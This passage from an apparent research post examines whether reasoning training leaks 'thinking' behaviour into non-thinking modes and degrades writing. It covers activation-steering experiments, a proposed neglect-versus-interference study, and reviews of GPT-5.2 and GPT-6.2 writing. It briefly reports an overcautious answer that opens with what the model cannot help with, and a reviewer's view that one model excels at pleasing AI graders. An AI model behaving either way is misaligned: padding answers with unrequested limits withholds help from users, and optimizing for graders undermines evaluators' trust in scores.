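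Longer responses alone don't prove that leakage caused the improvement, so the researchers intervened on the model's activations, the lists of 4,096 numbers that each layer computes for every token. They identified eight directions in this space that distinguish the original model's thinking mode from its non-thinking mode. While the trained model wrote its answers, the original model processed the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the researchers replaced the trained model's values along the eight directions with the original's and left everything else unchanged.

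The trained model's accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244, against 0.189 for the original (these figures come from a separate evaluation). The share of the gain that disappeared was:

(0.411 − 0.244) ÷ (0.411 − 0.189) = 75%

Resetting eight random directions removed none of the gain, and resetting the eight along which activations vary most removed 22%. In the reverse experiment, giving the original model the trained model's values along the thinking-related directions raised its accuracy to 0.300, which recovered half of the full gain. Each result comes from only 180 attempts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast with the random directions is large.

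The researchers also multiplied the change that training had made to the model's weights, to exaggerate its effect. When they tripled the change, 51% of responses contained the tag that closes a reasoning trace, although the model had never opened one. Accuracy reached at most 0.72, just below the original model's accuracy with thinking on.

Liu and Honavar (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Thinking Leakage*, using three models and three training methods. They used one direction, the average difference between the two modes at one layer. Pushing an untrained model along it reproduced 92–110% of the gain from the best training run. In the nine cases where training had both raised accuracy and moved the model towards thinking, pushing the trained model back removed 42–79% of the gain. In two other cases, training had moved the model away from thinking and made it worse. Reversing that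 shift raised accuracy, so the intervention probably does not lower accuracy simply by damaging the model.

Both studies tested only mathematics, so they don't show that the same thing happens with stories, where the pressure could be weaker. A mathematics checker scores only the answer, so second thoughts in the response don't lower the score, whereas a reward model would probably mark down a story in which the narrator says "wait, let me check". But a model could still start its response with an outline, or plan in ways that don't appear in the text.

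*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, though released as a non-thinking model, reasons at length and has no mode for answering directly. If the larger Instruct models behave the same way, the comparisons between the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B compare two reasoning models, and may understate the effect of thinking.

*Path-Lock Expert* separates the thinking and non-thinking modes within the network. On Qwen3-4B, non-thinking responses contained an average of 0.35 words like "hmm", compared with 6.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy in non-thinking mode rose by 9.3 points, so a model can improve at answering directly without thinking aloud. A network built this way could provide a cleaner control for the writing experiment.

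Researchers could also reset the thinking-related directions while each model writes with thinking off. In the invented example, with thinking off, RLVR raised the score from 50 to 53. If the reset lowered it to 51, leakage would account for 2 of the 3 points. But the reset might remove more than thinking, because directions that separate the two modes in mathematics could also affect tone or formality, which matter much more in a story. The researchers would need to find the directions again using stories and check that the reset doesn't harm the prose in other ways.

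### GPT-5.2: neglect or interference?

Users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," Sam Altman said at a developer meeting in January 2026, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another.

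GPT-5.2 was very capable in other respects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models on many benchmarks, ranked it second of 151 models at its release in December 2025. A general gain in capability evidently doesn't guarantee writing that users like better.

Altman says writing suffered because OpenAI put less effort into it. Training on code and mathematics could also damage writing directly. The start-up investor Y Combinator argues this in a call for companies to build better writing models, reprinted in *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026). Y Combinator claims that the rewards that improve code flatten voice and style, but cites no experiment to support this. It also says the major labs will always put coding ahead of style, which, like Altman's explanation, attributes the problem to a lack of effort on writing.

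The complaints fit both explanations, but they suggest that the reasoning trace wasn't the only problem. In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins quotes a blogger's review that found a flatter tone and a marked decline in GPT-5.2's instant mode, which is meant to answer immediately. If instant mode got worse, the cause is probably in the weights.

An experiment with three copies of one model could separate neglect from interference:

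| Copy | Training | If neglect is the cause | If interference is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writing only | Good writing | Good writing |
| B | The same writing, plus mathematics and code | As good as A | Worse than A |
| C | Mathematics and code only | Worse than A | Worse than A |

The informative comparison is between A and B, because both copies get the same training on writing. Most existing evidence resembles the comparison between A and C, or falls somewhere between the two. For example, when Bhaskar and colleagues mixed chat requests with mathematics problems, the model did worse on chat than one trained on chat alone. But the mathematics problems replaced half of the chat requests, so the model also had less practice at chat.

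If the problem is neglect, a developer can fix it by training more on writing, without giving up any performance in mathematics. But if mathematics training interferes with writing, each further round would make the writing somewhat worse unless the developer keeps repairing it or uses separate models.

### Writing in OpenAI's later models

OpenAI promised that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5. Soon afterward, Thurrott's *ChatGPT New GPT-5.3 Instant Model Aims to Improve “Everyday Usability”* quoted the company as saying that GPT-5.3 Instant helps users write "resonant, imaginative, and immersive prose". If the improvement was real, OpenAI achieved it quickly and in a model designed to answer without long thinking. That fits the explanation that training had neglected writing, but it doesn't rule out interference from reasoning training, because extra training on writing can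 hide damage as well as make up for lost practice.

Users also judge writing partly by things that have little to do with prose. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.2 Instant begins with a long explanation of what it can't help with, while GPT-5.3 Instant goes straight to the answer. Users may well think the newer model writes better for that reason alone.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports dozens of scores for coding, science, computer use and security, but none for creative writing. It describes clear, well-structured documents that match a user's style, but gives little information about fiction. Sudowrite, which makes software for authors, was more encouraging in *New AI Model* (2026). It thought the prose sounded "a bit more human than prior GPTs" in early tests, but did not yet know how well the model handled long fiction.

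GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and drew the same complaints as GPT-5.2. In *深度实测 GPT-6.2*, a hands-on test for the Chinese technology site ifanr, Zhang (2026) reports that within 12 hours of the launch users were criticising the model for giving terse answers and writing less well than before. Zhang was impressed by its 3D models and web design but found that its writing needed work.

Brevity may account for some of this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, and Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that the model writes more concisely by default. OpenAI's guide suggests reconsidering prompts that ask for concise answers. A model that has learned to save tokens may write abrupt prose whether or not its training included much mathematics. Instructing the model to write at a fixed length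 would show how much of the problem remains.

Reviewers may not all have tested the same version of the model. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that OpenAI made substantial changes in the three to four days before the launch. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI believes some reviewers missed these changes, though he agreed that the company still has to improve the model's creative taste.

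Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will value. If he is right, LLM judges would be especially unreliable on its writing, and only human readers could show whether the writing had improved.

Altman responded to the criticism by promising to make the next releases nicer to work with. If their writing improves while their mathematics keeps getting better, that would show that both can improve together. To find out whether mathematics training still does some harm to writing, OpenAI would need to have readers compare stories from the models it saves before and after that stage of training.
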